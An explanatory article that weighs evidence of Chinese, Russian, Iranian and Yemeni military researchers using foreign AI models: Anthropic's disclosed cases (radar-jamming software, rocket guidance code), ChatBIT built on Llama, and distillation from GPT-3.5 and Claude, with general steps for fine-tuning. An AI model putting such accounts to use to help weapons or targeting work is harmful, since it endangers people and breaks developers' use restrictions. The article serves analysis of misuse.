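# Military use of foreign frontier AI models by rival armed forces

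## What does it mean for a rival's armed forces to use a foreign AI model?

In September 2026 the American AI company Anthropic disclosed that a defence researcher in China had used its model Claude to write software for jamming an opponent's radars and suppressing its air defences. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the researcher had links to the Academy of Military Sciences, the central research body of China's armed forces, and midway through the work changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

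Claude is a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to answer questions and write prose and computer code. Armed forces want such models for much the same reasons as offices do, and also for military purposes. In DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025), Pentagon officials list coding for cyber operations, question-answering for military decisions and tailored content for influence campaigns. The US military gets its models by contract. GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon launched in December 2025, opened with Google's Gemini, and officials soon announced that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, would follow.

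A rival's armed forces usually cannot sign such a contract, but their researchers may use a foreign model anyway, against the developer's rules. They may also download a publicly released model, or train their own model on a foreign model's answers. Chinese researchers' use of American models is the best documented case, though Anthropic has also reported weapons or military reconnaissance work by users in Russia, Iran and Yemen.

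### Frontier, closed and open-weight models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best performance of its time. The best models improve quickly, so many of those in the documented military cases were no longer frontier models by the time outsiders read about them. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, reviewed dozens of Chinese papers for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, and puts the delay between experiment and publication at one to two years. Papers from 2024 to 2026 therefore mostly describe work with models from 2023 and 2024.

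Some of the models used were never among the most capable. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close ties to the weapons industry, generated training data with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model of its generation, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a republished Reuters report. The cases Anthropic itself reported are more recent, but nearly all involve its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Its most capable classes, Fable and Mythos, appeared in only one case, which concerned copying rather than weapons.

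What a developer can do about a military user depends mostly on how it distributes the model. A closed model stays on the servers of the developer or a partner. People reach it through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another and receive the answers. A research team can use an API to put thousands of questions to a model automatically. Every request passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can set terms, look for violations and cut a user off. OpenAI's policies, as Cheung notes, rule out national-security and intelligence uses that the company has not approved. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China or to firms under Beijing's control.

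Anyone can download the parameters (the numbers set during training) of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Meta's Llama is the most important American example here. Once a copy is on a military network, the developer cannot see what happens to it, take it back or shut it off, even if the licence forbids military use.

Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), another Reuters report, notes that the practice is legal in itself and common across the industry. The dispute is over unauthorised distillation, which breaks the teacher's terms of use and which American officials and companies also call adversarial or illicit. Distillation appeals to military users because it transfers some of a closed model's abilities to a model that no foreign company can switch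 off.

In practice people mix these routes. The researcher with the Taiwan scenario used Claude but also ran a self-hosted model on an internal network and connected the targeting software to that model. Anthropic's ban ended Claude's help with the project but presumably left the software and the local model in place.

### The Chinese institutions

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed force of China's ruling Communist Party. According to the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), the PLA measures itself against the United States and expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. This is an adversary's assessment, but it explains why Washington treats even a modest software project at a PLA institute as a security matter.

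PLA units often appear in public under a five-digit number that hides their name and function, so outsiders have to infer both. Researchers from Unit 96941 published a paper in 2025 on their use of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise military source code. Reuters, as carried by AsiaOne, describes the unit as a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. Cheung thinks the unit behind this work may belong to the Rocket Force, the PLA's missile service, because that service uses the numbers beginning with 96. Both descriptions could be right, but neither is certain.

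Two PLA research bodies recur in the literature. The Academy of Military Sciences leads and coordinates military science for the whole PLA, from doctrine to technology, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *China Defence Universities Tracker*. The National University of Defense Technology is the PLA's best-known science and engineering university. Both are part of the armed forces, so a paper from either is military research.

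The Seven Sons of National Defence are a harder case. They are Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Harbin Institute of Technology, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, Nanjing University of Science and Technology, and Northwestern Polytechnical University. On paper they are civilian, but they answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also oversees the defence industry. *China Defence Universities Tracker* (Joske, 2019) found that about half of their research spending went to defence and that more than 10,000 of their graduates joined the defence research sector each year, just under 30% of those who found jobs. Joske considered "defence universities" the more accurate name. The figures date from 2016 to 2018, but the ties have probably not loosened, because *ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker*,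 published in The Strategist, reports that dozens of top Chinese universities have since deepened their work with state arms manufacturers.

Those manufacturers are 12 state-owned conglomerates. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) makes radars and other military electronics, China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) makes missiles and space launchers, and China North Industries Group Corporation (NORINCO) makes weapons for land forces. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, a study by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, examines 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Among state-owned firms, CETC, CASC and NORINCO won the most contracts. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were firms that declare no state ownership, and two-thirds of those firms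 were founded after 2010.

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of making civilian technology and institutions serve the armed forces, and vice versa. President Hu Jintao promoted it in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a national strategy and personally oversees the commission in charge. Analysts disagree about how far it reaches. Cheung describes a system that "dissolves the boundary between civilian laboratories and the defense establishment". Joske argued that barriers remained and that universities varied considerably in how closely they worked with the military, while CSET could not tell whether the policy had brought in the new vendors. The US Department of Defense reports that in July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for further reforms to promote fusion, which suggests that the leadership considered it incomplete.

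On the more cautious reading, which fits this evidence better, a Chinese university address does not make a paper military. Calling a researcher or firm "military-linked" requires a specific tie: membership of the PLA, ownership by an arms company, defence funding, a contract or a stated military mission.

### A ladder of use

The statement "the PLA uses ChatGPT" could mean anything from a lecturer mentioning ChatGPT in a survey article to a missile battery depending on it. These possibilities can be divided into six levels.

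1. Testing or citing a model. A group at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, for example, tested how GPT-4o and two versions of Claude responded to doctored pictures of tanks and warships.
2. Using it as a research tool, for drafting, coding, translation or gathering information. The editor of an internal Chinese defence publication used Claude in this way to prepare briefings on foreign directed-energy weapons.
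3. Adapting it or training on its outputs. Unit 96941 did the latter with GPT-3.5; the former produced ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool on a Llama base and the subject of Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*.
4. Building a military system with its help. The model contributes design work or code, whether or not it forms part of the finished product. The software with the Taiwan scenario belongs here.
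5. Buying such a system. The usual evidence is a procurement notice, which is a published request for bids or a contract award.
6. Fielding it, which means that a unit has the system in service.

Evidence that an armed force has reached one stage of using a model does not show that it has reached the next. In November 2024 the PLA invited bids for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives, but Reuters, in a story carried by the Taipei Times (2025), could not establish whether anyone had ever supplied them. Patent applications are evidence of an even earlier stage. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, found a December 2024 application in which a state-owned defence institute proposed to train a military language model on several kinds of intelligence data, which shows only that the institute had the idea. Even a weapons test does not show that a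 weapon is in use. A group in northern Yemen wrote guidance software with Claude and test-fired a rocket, but the test apparently failed, and Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* reports that Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek, a Chinese model. The tenders are good evidence that PLA units wanted language models, but on their own they don't show that the units wanted foreign ones. The use of distillation doesn't by itself show that a foreign model was involved either. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology used it to shrink an image-processing model for drones, but Reuters' account does not identify an American teacher model.

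Summaries of the field tend to skip stages of military adoption. Cheung writes that distilled models "are either already being used, or are proposed to be used" in surveillance and in military and cyber operations, but most of the stages lie between a proposal and actual use. Neither Cheung nor Reuters identifies a weapon in PLA service that depends on an American model.

The ladder sorts evidence by how far a project has progressed, which is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. An Iran-linked user had Claude help compile handbooks on US naval positions from public data, with targeting recommendations. This is research assistance, the second rung, but it could be more dangerous to a ship's crew than an ambitious prototype that never leaves the laboratory.

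### Who counts as a rival

An armed force is a rival user of an AI model when the state it serves and the developer's home state treat each other as military competitors or adversaries. A PLA institute's use of Gemini would therefore count, but the Pentagon's does not. The definition applies in both directions, so an American defence contractor's use of a Chinese open-weight model would also count, even if the Chinese developer had no objection.

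It is often unclear whether the user of a foreign model works for an armed force, or for which one. Anthropic traced a project for an autonomous drone swarm to freelancers in Russia who said that the Ministry of Defence, among others, had funded them. The company could not verify the claim and judged that the team was not a state entity. The group in Yemen had weapons programmes, but Anthropic does not name the force it worked for. Such cases are better evidence of what people with military aims can do with a foreign model than of what an army has decided to do.

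Intelligence services hack for many reasons, so their operations count as military use only when someone has identified a military unit behind them or a military purpose. In one Russian espionage operation that relied on Claude, the operators stole the development kit for a drone's vision system and copied mailboxes at drone-component makers, which is military enough to count. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. That theft does not count, even though the same people carried it out with the same tools.

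### Events from 2023 to November 2026

- January 2023: the two-year run of PLA contract awards in CSET's data begins.
- June 2024: six Chinese researchers publish the ChatBIT paper.
- July 2024: the Communist Party's Central Committee calls for reforms to advance military-civil fusion.
- June 2025: Recorded Future judges that the foreign models in PLA use very likely include some from Meta and OpenAI.
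- October 2025: Reuters reports on the PLA tenders that mention DeepSeek.
- December 2025: the Pentagon tells Congress that Chinese language models narrowed the gap with American ones during 2024.
- February 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic accuse Chinese competitors of distilling their models.
- April 2026: the White House alleges "industrial-scale campaigns" of distillation.
- July 2026: Cheung and Reuters publish their reviews of Chinese military-linked papers.
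- September 2026: Anthropic publishes its weapons cases, and US authorities publicly accuse Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale.
- 16 November 2026: Washington announces further limits on China's access to advanced chips.
- 17 November 2026: Reuters, drawing on more than 300 documents, reports that distillation of American models has spread into mainstream Chinese industry.

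## What can papers, patents and procurement records prove?

Much of the public evidence comes from Chinese researchers' own writing. Reuters published the largest review of it at the end of July 2026. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) drew on more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had analysed over 60 of the papers and shared the research exclusively with Reuters. Reuters then checked the literature and found about two dozen more military-linked cases, according to AsiaOne.

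The 80 works in the total are not all military projects built on American models. Cheung's published article names about 15 Chinese works, including a legal essay on whether bans on distillation are enforceable and a survey of other people's attacks on chatbots. Reuters describes five papers but does not identify an American model for two of them, one on drone vision and one on target recognition at sea. In a third, researchers at the PLA's Army Engineering University proposed ways to stop others from distilling a model, according to the fuller copy of the story on the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline.

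Of the cases that Cheung and Reuters describe in print, only the Unit 96941 paper seems to combine PLA authors with distillation from a named American model. Neither Cheung nor Reuters has published a full list of the documents or the search terms, so outsiders cannot work out how many of the 80 meet both criteria.

### Journal papers

A journal paper is good evidence that certain people at a certain institution worked on a problem, and it usually identifies the model. That covers the first three rungs of the ladder (testing a model, using it for research, and adapting it or training on its outputs). A paper about a working military prototype can also be evidence of the fourth. Papers normally can't show that a system was bought or fielded, because other people do that later.

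Even a claim that a military unit used GPT-3.5 needs careful checking. The abstract of *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025), written by engineers at Unit 96941, follows almost sentence by sentence the abstract of *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization* (Su and McMillan, 2023), written by two researchers at the University of Notre Dame. Su and McMillan worked with open-source Java code and released GPT-3.5's answers for others to use. The Chinese abstract alone does not show whether the unit queried GPT-3.5 itself or gave it any military code, although Reuters reports that the code was sensitive and military.

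A paper from Xi'an gives much clearer evidence of access but much weaker evidence of a military link. In *Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models Based on Chain of Thought*, Li, Pu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 as the teacher for smaller models, and they list the prices they paid for OpenAI's API. Cheung presents the work as a collaboration with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force. However, four of the five authors are at Xidian University, and the fifth was a master's student at the armed police's engineering university. They mention no military user, and they tested the small models on eight public sets of puzzles, such as arithmetic problems and coin flips. On simple addition and subtraction problems, GPT-3.5 reached 91% accuracy and the best small model 14%.

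Cheung mistakenly writes that the researchers manually corrected weaker outputs. In the original paper, Li and colleagues describe a filter that selects worked examples with the right answer.

### Why papers appear late, and what "floor" means

Cheung attributes the delay of one to two years to the internal review and publication cycles of Chinese journals. The dates printed on civilian papers mostly fit that delay, though they vary a good deal. *New method for text sentiment classification based on knowledge distillation* (Wang, Liu and Feng, 2025) appeared in print almost 21 months after submission. *Few-shot news topic classification method based on knowledge enhancement and prompt learning* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) took 12 months to reach print but appeared online after seven. Li and colleagues submitted their paper on 2 April 2024, and it appeared in the May issue.

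These figures leave out the time between the experiment and submission. They also come from civilian journals, and a military journal may add a security review. One to two years is a reasonable default when a journal doesn't print the submission date.

Cheung calls the findings "the floor of current PRC capabilities, not a ceiling", partly because of this delay and partly because Chinese institutions have reasons to keep quiet. Distilling an American model may bring legal trouble, and admitting to it undercuts Beijing's claim of technological self-reliance. Both are sound reasons to treat the findings as a minimum, as far as ability goes. A team that could distil GPT-3.5 in 2024 can presumably do at least as much today with a better teacher model, unless it has lost access.

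The argument is weaker for the amount of military use. Some of the papers involve no military user, so a count of papers can overstate that amount as well as understate it. If the most sensitive projects stay secret, harmless ones will also be overrepresented in journals, and outsiders can infer little about the typical secret project from a typical published paper.

### Reasons to discount a paper

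Academics can easily add a sentence about possible military applications to a paper, and doing so may help them win a grant or publish in a defence journal. Chinese central and local governments also direct subsidies and research funding towards models small enough to run on drones and satellites, according to MyJoyOnline. Distillation is a standard way to make such models, so Chinese researchers would be writing many papers about it even if no American model were available to them.

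Admissions of difficulty deserve more trust than claims of success, because an author trying to impress a funder could have painted a rosier picture. In November 2023, researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences complained that they had no language model designed for intelligence on defence technology and too little text to train one, partly because state secrets are hard to use as training data. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* includes this among the risks and obstacles that PLA authors discuss. However, researchers may also complain about missing tools in order to get funding.

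Keyword searches can also return false matches. The Chinese term for "large model" covers systems that aren't generative, so Recorded Future counted a mention as generative AI only when other information confirmed it. "Distillation" is just as broad. Su and McMillan call image classification a classic application of the technique, and the teacher model there is often a larger image model. A search for "distillation" plus a PLA address will therefore find papers, perhaps including the one on drone vision, that have nothing to do with OpenAI or Anthropic.

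### A worked example: the North University of China paper

Reuters cites the North University of China paper as its example of military-linked use of Claude. The researchers used Claude 3 Haiku to make training data for a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories.

Three of Cheung's footnotes (9, 10 and 13) do not match the text, which makes it harder to establish who wrote the text-classifier paper. Cheung credits the classifier to Jiang Biyi and colleagues, but the title listed under Jiang's name concerns attacks on image-reading models in military command systems. That title belongs with the experiment on doctored pictures of tanks and warships. "Low-resource text new strategy classification in hardware-limited environments" is the title that fits a text classifier. Yin Zhaoyu, Song Wen'ai and Liu Honghao published it in the journal *Modern Electronics Technique* in 2025,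 so the classifier is almost certainly their work.

Because of the mix-up, a reader who followed the footnotes would connect a social media tool with specialists in military command systems. They would also credit Yin with watermark-removal research from the PLA's Cyberspace Force and its Information Engineering University.

Cheung also describes distillation from Claude, so the two accounts agree on the model. Neither Cheung nor Reuters explains how a team in China got access to it.

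The title suggests that the paper uses synthetic examples because the method suits people with few labelled texts and modest computers. According to Cheung, the paper proposes the classifier for "social media monitoring and content moderation systems". This is a censorship or public-security application, and Cheung discusses it under that heading, separately from the PLA papers.

The university has its roots in the ordnance industry, but neither Cheung nor Reuters reports a military user, a PLA author, a defence grant or a contract for this project. A defence grant in the paper's acknowledgements would change the assessment. Without one, this is good evidence that a university close to the arms industry trained a model on Claude's outputs, which is the third rung, but poor evidence of military use, and the application was still a proposal.

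### Patents and procurement notices

A patent application shows that an institution worked out a method and wanted legal rights to it. Recorded Future found PLA applications for producing open-source intelligence reports, processing satellite images and extracting events from data. The applicant does not need a finished product and benefits from describing the invention broadly, so an application alone proves, at most, a design for the fourth rung. Under Chinese law, the patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, or sooner if the applicant asks. The December 2024 application for a military language model, for example, was public by the time Recorded Future's study appeared in 2025.

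Procurement notices usually appear sooner than the other Chinese sources, because a unit has to request bids before it buys. It also has to describe its needs well enough for suppliers to respond, which keeps it fairly honest about what it wants. It can still identify itself only by a unit number or buy its most sensitive systems without public notice. A request shows demand, and only a contract award reaches the fifth rung. The thousands of PLA contract awards studied by CSET reach that rung for AI in general, but a buyer's notice doesn't have to name the model a supplier has built on.

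Sellers are less reliable sources than buyers. Recorded Future judges that the PLA is "likely" using DeepSeek for intelligence work, based on a Chinese defence contractor's claim to have supplied a tool for this. It warns that companies selling intelligence tools probably have an incentive to exaggerate how well the tools work, and does not try to verify their technical claims. A contractor's advertisement is therefore some evidence that it made a sale, but almost no evidence of how well the tool performs.

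Recorded Future matches its wording to its sources. It says the PLA "has demonstrated clear interest" in generative AI for intelligence, has designed methods and systems, and "has likely procured" the technology, but that the extent to which the PLA will integrate it "remains unclear". A headline that reduces this to "the PLA uses AI for intelligence" omits the differences between interest, design, procurement and integration, and how confident Recorded Future is about each.

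### Developers' investigations and government statements

The developer of a closed model can see users' requests, which journal readers cannot. By investigating accounts, it can therefore find work that users never meant to publish. Such an investigation can reach the fourth rung if the user had the model write parts of a military system. The developer can also find such work sooner, because it does not have to wait for a journal to publish it.

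An AI company can't see what happens after a user copies code to another machine, so it will rarely learn whether a military unit fielded the result. It also can't see open-weight models running elsewhere or closed-model users who escape its monitoring. It usually has to infer who the user is, and it chooses which cases to disclose. Outsiders would need Anthropic's data to check the link it drew between the Taiwan software and the Academy of Military Sciences. Disclosing such cases makes a developer look vigilant and supports the argument for restricting Chinese competitors, though it also reveals that barred users got in. These motives are a reason to seek confirmation, but not to dismiss the cases. OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked for comment on the Chinese papers, so its account of the Unit 96941 case is missing.

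Governments could in principle reach the sixth rung, because their intelligence services may know what a unit has in service, but in public they mostly offer conclusions without the evidence. Cheung cites US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in July 2026 that the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. These watermarks are hidden statistical patterns in a model's output that can carry over into a model trained on that output. If the finding is right, it establishes where some of the training data came from, but not who collected the data or whether any armed force uses the resulting models.

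The April 2026 White House accusation of "industrial-scale" distillation likewise concerned copying American models, not any particular military system. Washington has an interest in justifying its export controls, and Beijing in denying dependence. China rejects the accusations as "hegemonism" and argues that American firms do similar things. The Chinese company Moonshot denies the Trump administration's allegation that it built its Kimi K3 model through distillation. The White House, the Pentagon, China's foreign ministry and the PLA did not answer Reuters' questions about the military papers.

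### A checklist for new claims

1. Find the original document, and match it by title and authors. Footnote numbers and translated summaries go wrong.
2. Look for a specific military tie, such as defence funding. One co-author's address is weak evidence.
3. Identify the exact model, and whether the team queried it, downloaded it or reused answers that someone else had collected.
4. Date the work by its submission date and model version. The year of publication may be two years too late.
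5. Ask who gains from the claim. Discount a seller's account of performance more heavily than a buyer's description of a need.
6. Put the claim on the highest rung that the evidence reaches. "Could be used for" is a proposal.
7. For fielding, look for evidence from the unit that operates the system. Acceptance or maintenance records would count, as would a detailed account of troops using it on duty, captured equipment that outsiders can examine, or a developer's logs of sustained operational use by an identified unit. Something must also tie the fielded system to the foreign model.

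## How have military researchers adapted open-weight models such as Llama?

Most of this work relies on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on examples from one field. Banks and hospitals do the same. The original developer has already taught the model language and general knowledge, which is the expensive part, so a small team can do the rest on modest equipment.

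### From download to closed network

1. Download the base weights, which are the parameters as the developer released them. For a version of Llama with 13 billion parameters they fill about 26 gigabytes, less than many video games.
2. Assemble a domain dataset. Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *SALUTE*, a South Korean project to adapt models to defence, drew on open-access US military doctrine, government documents and a decade of defence news.
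3. Train the model further. Park and colleagues did this in three rounds, first on the raw texts, then on instructions paired with good answers, and finally on examples of preferred and less preferred answers. A simpler project may use only question-and-answer pairs.
4. Run the result on the user's own server, which can sit on a closed network with no connection to the internet.

The third step rarely changes all 13 billion parameters. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes a shortcut called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) as crucial to Chinese work on Llama. Most of a language model's parameters are in large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each table W unchanged and trains two much smaller tables, B and A, so that the adapted model calculates with W + BA. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama, a typical table has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or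 26.2 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 81,920 numbers, about 0.3% as many.

Armed forces have more reason than most users to run models locally, because a question sent to a foreign company reveals what the asker wants to know. Researchers at Unit 96941 trained a model to run entirely within Chinese military networks because they considered third-party models unsuitable for classified information, according to Aaj TV's *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a republished Reuters report. A local model can also keep working when an opponent jams communications. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (Zhang and Li, 2025) mentions MilChat, a system that works offline and answers questions about enemy equipment. Its makers used LoRA to adapt a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

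The drawback of isolating a model is that its information becomes outdated. In August 2024, two writers in PLA Daily, the Chinese armed forces' official newspaper, compared large models to encyclopaedias that can search only their training data and so depend on a supply of fresh intelligence, Recorded Future reports.

### ChatBIT

The best-known Chinese product of this method is ChatBIT. Zhang, Li and colleagues presented it in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, published in June 2024 in a journal of the National University of Defense Technology. Three of the six authors worked at Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, and one at Minzu University of China. The other two, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, worked at separate institutes of the Academy of Military Sciences. The Beijing Natural Science Foundation, a civilian body, funded the work, so its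 military tie lies in its authors and purpose.

The team wanted a model for open-source intelligence, the analysis of public information such as news and websites, but complained that existing models invented too many facts for this work. They collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune a 13-billion-parameter Llama to hold conversations and answer questions about military matters.

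Press accounts are inconsistent about which Llama model this was. A Reuters report carried by the South African site Daily Maverick calls it Llama 2 13B and dates its release to February 2023, but Llama 2 came out that July. Zhang and colleagues call it "LLaMA-13B", the name used for the first generation, which was released in February. Their base model was therefore well over a year old when they published.

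The researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that American academics had made by fine-tuning the same Llama model. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. Both measures count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. A fluent answer with one wrong number can score well, so the results are weak evidence of whether ChatBIT had stopped inventing facts. Cheung's 2024 article describes two examples from the paper. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT gave an accurate description and Vicuna gave a wrong one. ChatBIT also gave a more detailed explanation than Vicuna of two Chinese metrics for evaluating weapons.

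None of this compared ChatBIT with GPT-4, although the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* put ChatBIT at around 90% of GPT-4's performance. Reuters had written that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. The 90% figure belongs to Vicuna, and Cheung traces it to that model's launch announcement of March 2023. Vicuna's developers used GPT-4 as the judge and claimed 90% of the quality of ChatGPT, which then normally ran on the weaker GPT-3.5.

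The researchers did not explain how they defined performance or say whether ChatBIT had entered service, according to Reuters, which could not confirm the model's capabilities or computing power. They wrote that strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making "will be explored" later. According to Cheung's article, they argued that the model was ready for deployment in question-answering and operational support, which is far more than a few points on BLEU and ROUGE can justify. There is no sign of a buyer or a unit using ChatBIT, so it stays on the third rung.

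State arms companies were working with Llama 2 at about the same time. Researchers at the aircraft maker AVIC used it in a study of electronic warfare and reported scores 25–31% higher in a simulation, which does not measure success against a real radar. Researchers at a NORINCO institute explored using Llama 2 to make simulated troops behave more realistically in training exercises.

### Meta's licence and its limits

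In 2024, Meta's terms prohibited the use of its models for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". When Reuters asked about ChatBIT, Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, said any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta also said it took measures to prevent misuse, but Reuters noted that the company has few ways to enforce its rules on a public model.

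To enforce its licence restrictions, Meta would first have to learn of a violation, and ChatBIT came to light only because its makers published a paper. Meta could then terminate the licence, but it could not take the files back. Its remaining option would be a lawsuit, presumably in a Chinese court against institutes of the Chinese armed forces. Whether export law covers published weights is a separate question. Cheung calls the licence restrictions "paper tigers", which is fair in the PLA's case, but they still matter to companies that do business in the United States.

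Meta gave the weights of the first Llama only to researchers who applied for them, but a copy was circulating online within about a week of its release.

On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters story, Meta opened Llama to US government agencies and contractors working on defence and national security. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) gives the same date for Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 that the American company Scale AI had fine-tuned for military planning and the analysis of adversaries. Scale AI must have started that work earlier, so the policy change was probably not a reaction to ChatBIT. After the change, Meta still objected to certain armed forces using Llama, but no longer to military use in general.

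### Alarm and deflation

Cheung told Reuters that this was the first substantial evidence of PLA experts systematically researching open models, especially Meta's, for military purposes. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, questioned what the researchers had achieved. She called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) that developers use to train most models.

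Pineau's comparison mixes up two stages of training. The trillions of tokens are for training a base model, and the first 13-billion-parameter Llama had already been trained on about one trillion. For fine-tuning, 100,000 dialogues is an ordinary amount; Vicuna's makers used about 70,000 conversations. Small fine-tunes can also work. The French-language study *O_FT@EvalLLM2025* (2025) describes adapting a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral for defence. The adapted versions improved in defence knowledge and tasks without becoming worse at general tasks.

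Pineau was probably right that ChatBIT mattered little. The base model was small and old, ChatBIT improved only slightly on Vicuna, and the tests could not establish that it was reliable. Meta had an obvious interest in downplaying the matter, but the published results support her view.

Cheung's word "systematically" is better supported now than in late 2024, when it rested on a handful of papers. Recorded Future later found patent applications in which several PLA institutes named Llama in their designs. ChatBIT co-author Geng Guotong and colleagues filed one of them on 13 December 2024, six weeks after Meta called PLA use unauthorised. They listed Llama among the models for a method of turning English-language websites into Chinese news briefs.

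Cheung's 2024 article overstates the effects of adapted Llama models. It concludes that they "are improving the country's national defense capabilities", but it cites only papers and simulations and does not identify any unit that became more capable. The PLA's gain from ChatBIT was most likely practice. The team can apply its dataset and experience to a better base model from any developer.

### Which models do PLA researchers use now?

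In its June 2025 study, Recorded Future judged that the PLA and the Chinese defence industry had "very likely" adapted both foreign and domestic models for intelligence work. It also judged that they were likely prioritising specialised, fine-tuned models because general ones had proved too limited. The table lists its main patent findings alongside the projects described above and a later project from CETC, the state electronics group.

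| Date | Institution | Intended use | Open-weight models named | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Academy of Military Sciences and two universities | Military question-answering | Llama 13B | Zhang and colleagues |
| August 2024 | NORINCO institute | Simulated troops | Llama 2 | Cheung |
| October 2024 | AVIC | Electronic warfare research | Llama 2 | Cheung |
| October 2024 | National University of Defense Technology | Processing satellite images | Llama 2 7B, Code Llama 7B | Recorded Future |
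| October 2024 | Ordnance Science and Research Academy (NORINCO) | Support for all stages of intelligence work | ChatGLM | Recorded Future |
| December 2024 | Academy of Military Sciences | News briefs | Llama, BLOOM, ChatGLM, Qwen, Baichuan | Recorded Future |
| November 2025 | CETC | Reports on simulated battles | DeepSeek-R1-70B, Qwen3 | Zhang and Li |

ChatGLM, Qwen, Baichuan and DeepSeek are Chinese. BLOOM comes from BigScience, an international research project.

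The most ambitious plan came from the Ordnance Science and Research Academy, which applied for a patent in October 2024 and received it in May 2025. (Recorded Future's summary dates the application to December, but its detailed account and the patent record give October.) The academy proposed to fine-tune ChatGLM on reports from human sources, intercepted signals, satellite imagery and technical data on weapons, with military specialists checking the training examples. A plan like this needs a model that runs locally, because nobody could send such material to an American company's servers.

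A patent application can name a model that the applicant never used. In September 2024 another institute of the Academy of Military Sciences listed Llama in an application alongside Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow, three models that Google DeepMind never released to the public. The institute is very unlikely to have used those three, and it may have mentioned Llama only as background too.

Recorded Future found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in PLA and defence-industry procurement records, mostly from late 2023 onwards, but only three likely purchases or attempted purchases for intelligence work. In one of them, a shipbuilding research institute asked for a tool that worked through an "OpenAI interface", and Recorded Future concludes that the institute was likely seeking OpenAI's technology. This inference is weak because many other models, including Chinese ones, accept requests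 in OpenAI's format, and engineers commonly call the format by the company's name.

By 2025 Chinese teams had little reason to start from Llama. Many Chinese labs had initially built on it, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, but had since produced strong models of their own. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that in mid-2025 the model-sharing site held more than 113,000 models based on Qwen and about 27,000 based on Llama. Chinese researchers had also complained that Llama had been trained on too little Chinese text. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, add that PLA authors value DeepSeek because it runs on Huawei's chips and reduces dependence on Western suppliers. The PLA turned to DeepSeek in its tenders in 2025.

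In the CETC project, the way the team organised the work made more difference than the choice of model. Zhang and Li installed three open-weight models on their own server, without fine-tuning them, and had them write reports on simulated battles. They broke the job into steps and added tools for charts and calculations. Three people scored the reports out of ten. Averaged over five kinds of report, DeepSeek-R1-70B got 7.7, the smaller Qwen3-32B 7.6 and the much larger Qwen3-235B 8.2. Without the added steps and tools, DeepSeek-R1-70B averaged 6.2. The scores are a rough guide, because they are subjective and partly reflect layout.

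One of the three models was probably based on an American one. The full DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, and the 70-billion version that DeepSeek released in January 2025 is Meta's Llama 3.3, fine-tuned on R1's answers. Zhang and Li do not say where their copy came from, but it was almost certainly this version. If so, a state arms company was using a model derived from Llama a year after Meta's complaint, though it would have lost almost nothing by using the smaller Qwen instead.

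Cheung's 2026 review describes no new project that fine-tuned Llama. Some may still emerge, because Cheung was looking for distillation and papers are published some time after the work is done. The American models in the review are mostly closed ones such as GPT-3.5 and Claude, and researchers used several of them as teacher models for distillation.

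## How does distillation carry a foreign model's abilities into a military system?

Fine-tuning needs example answers. ChatBIT's makers collected theirs from dialogues on the internet, but in distillation a stronger model writes them.

### The original method

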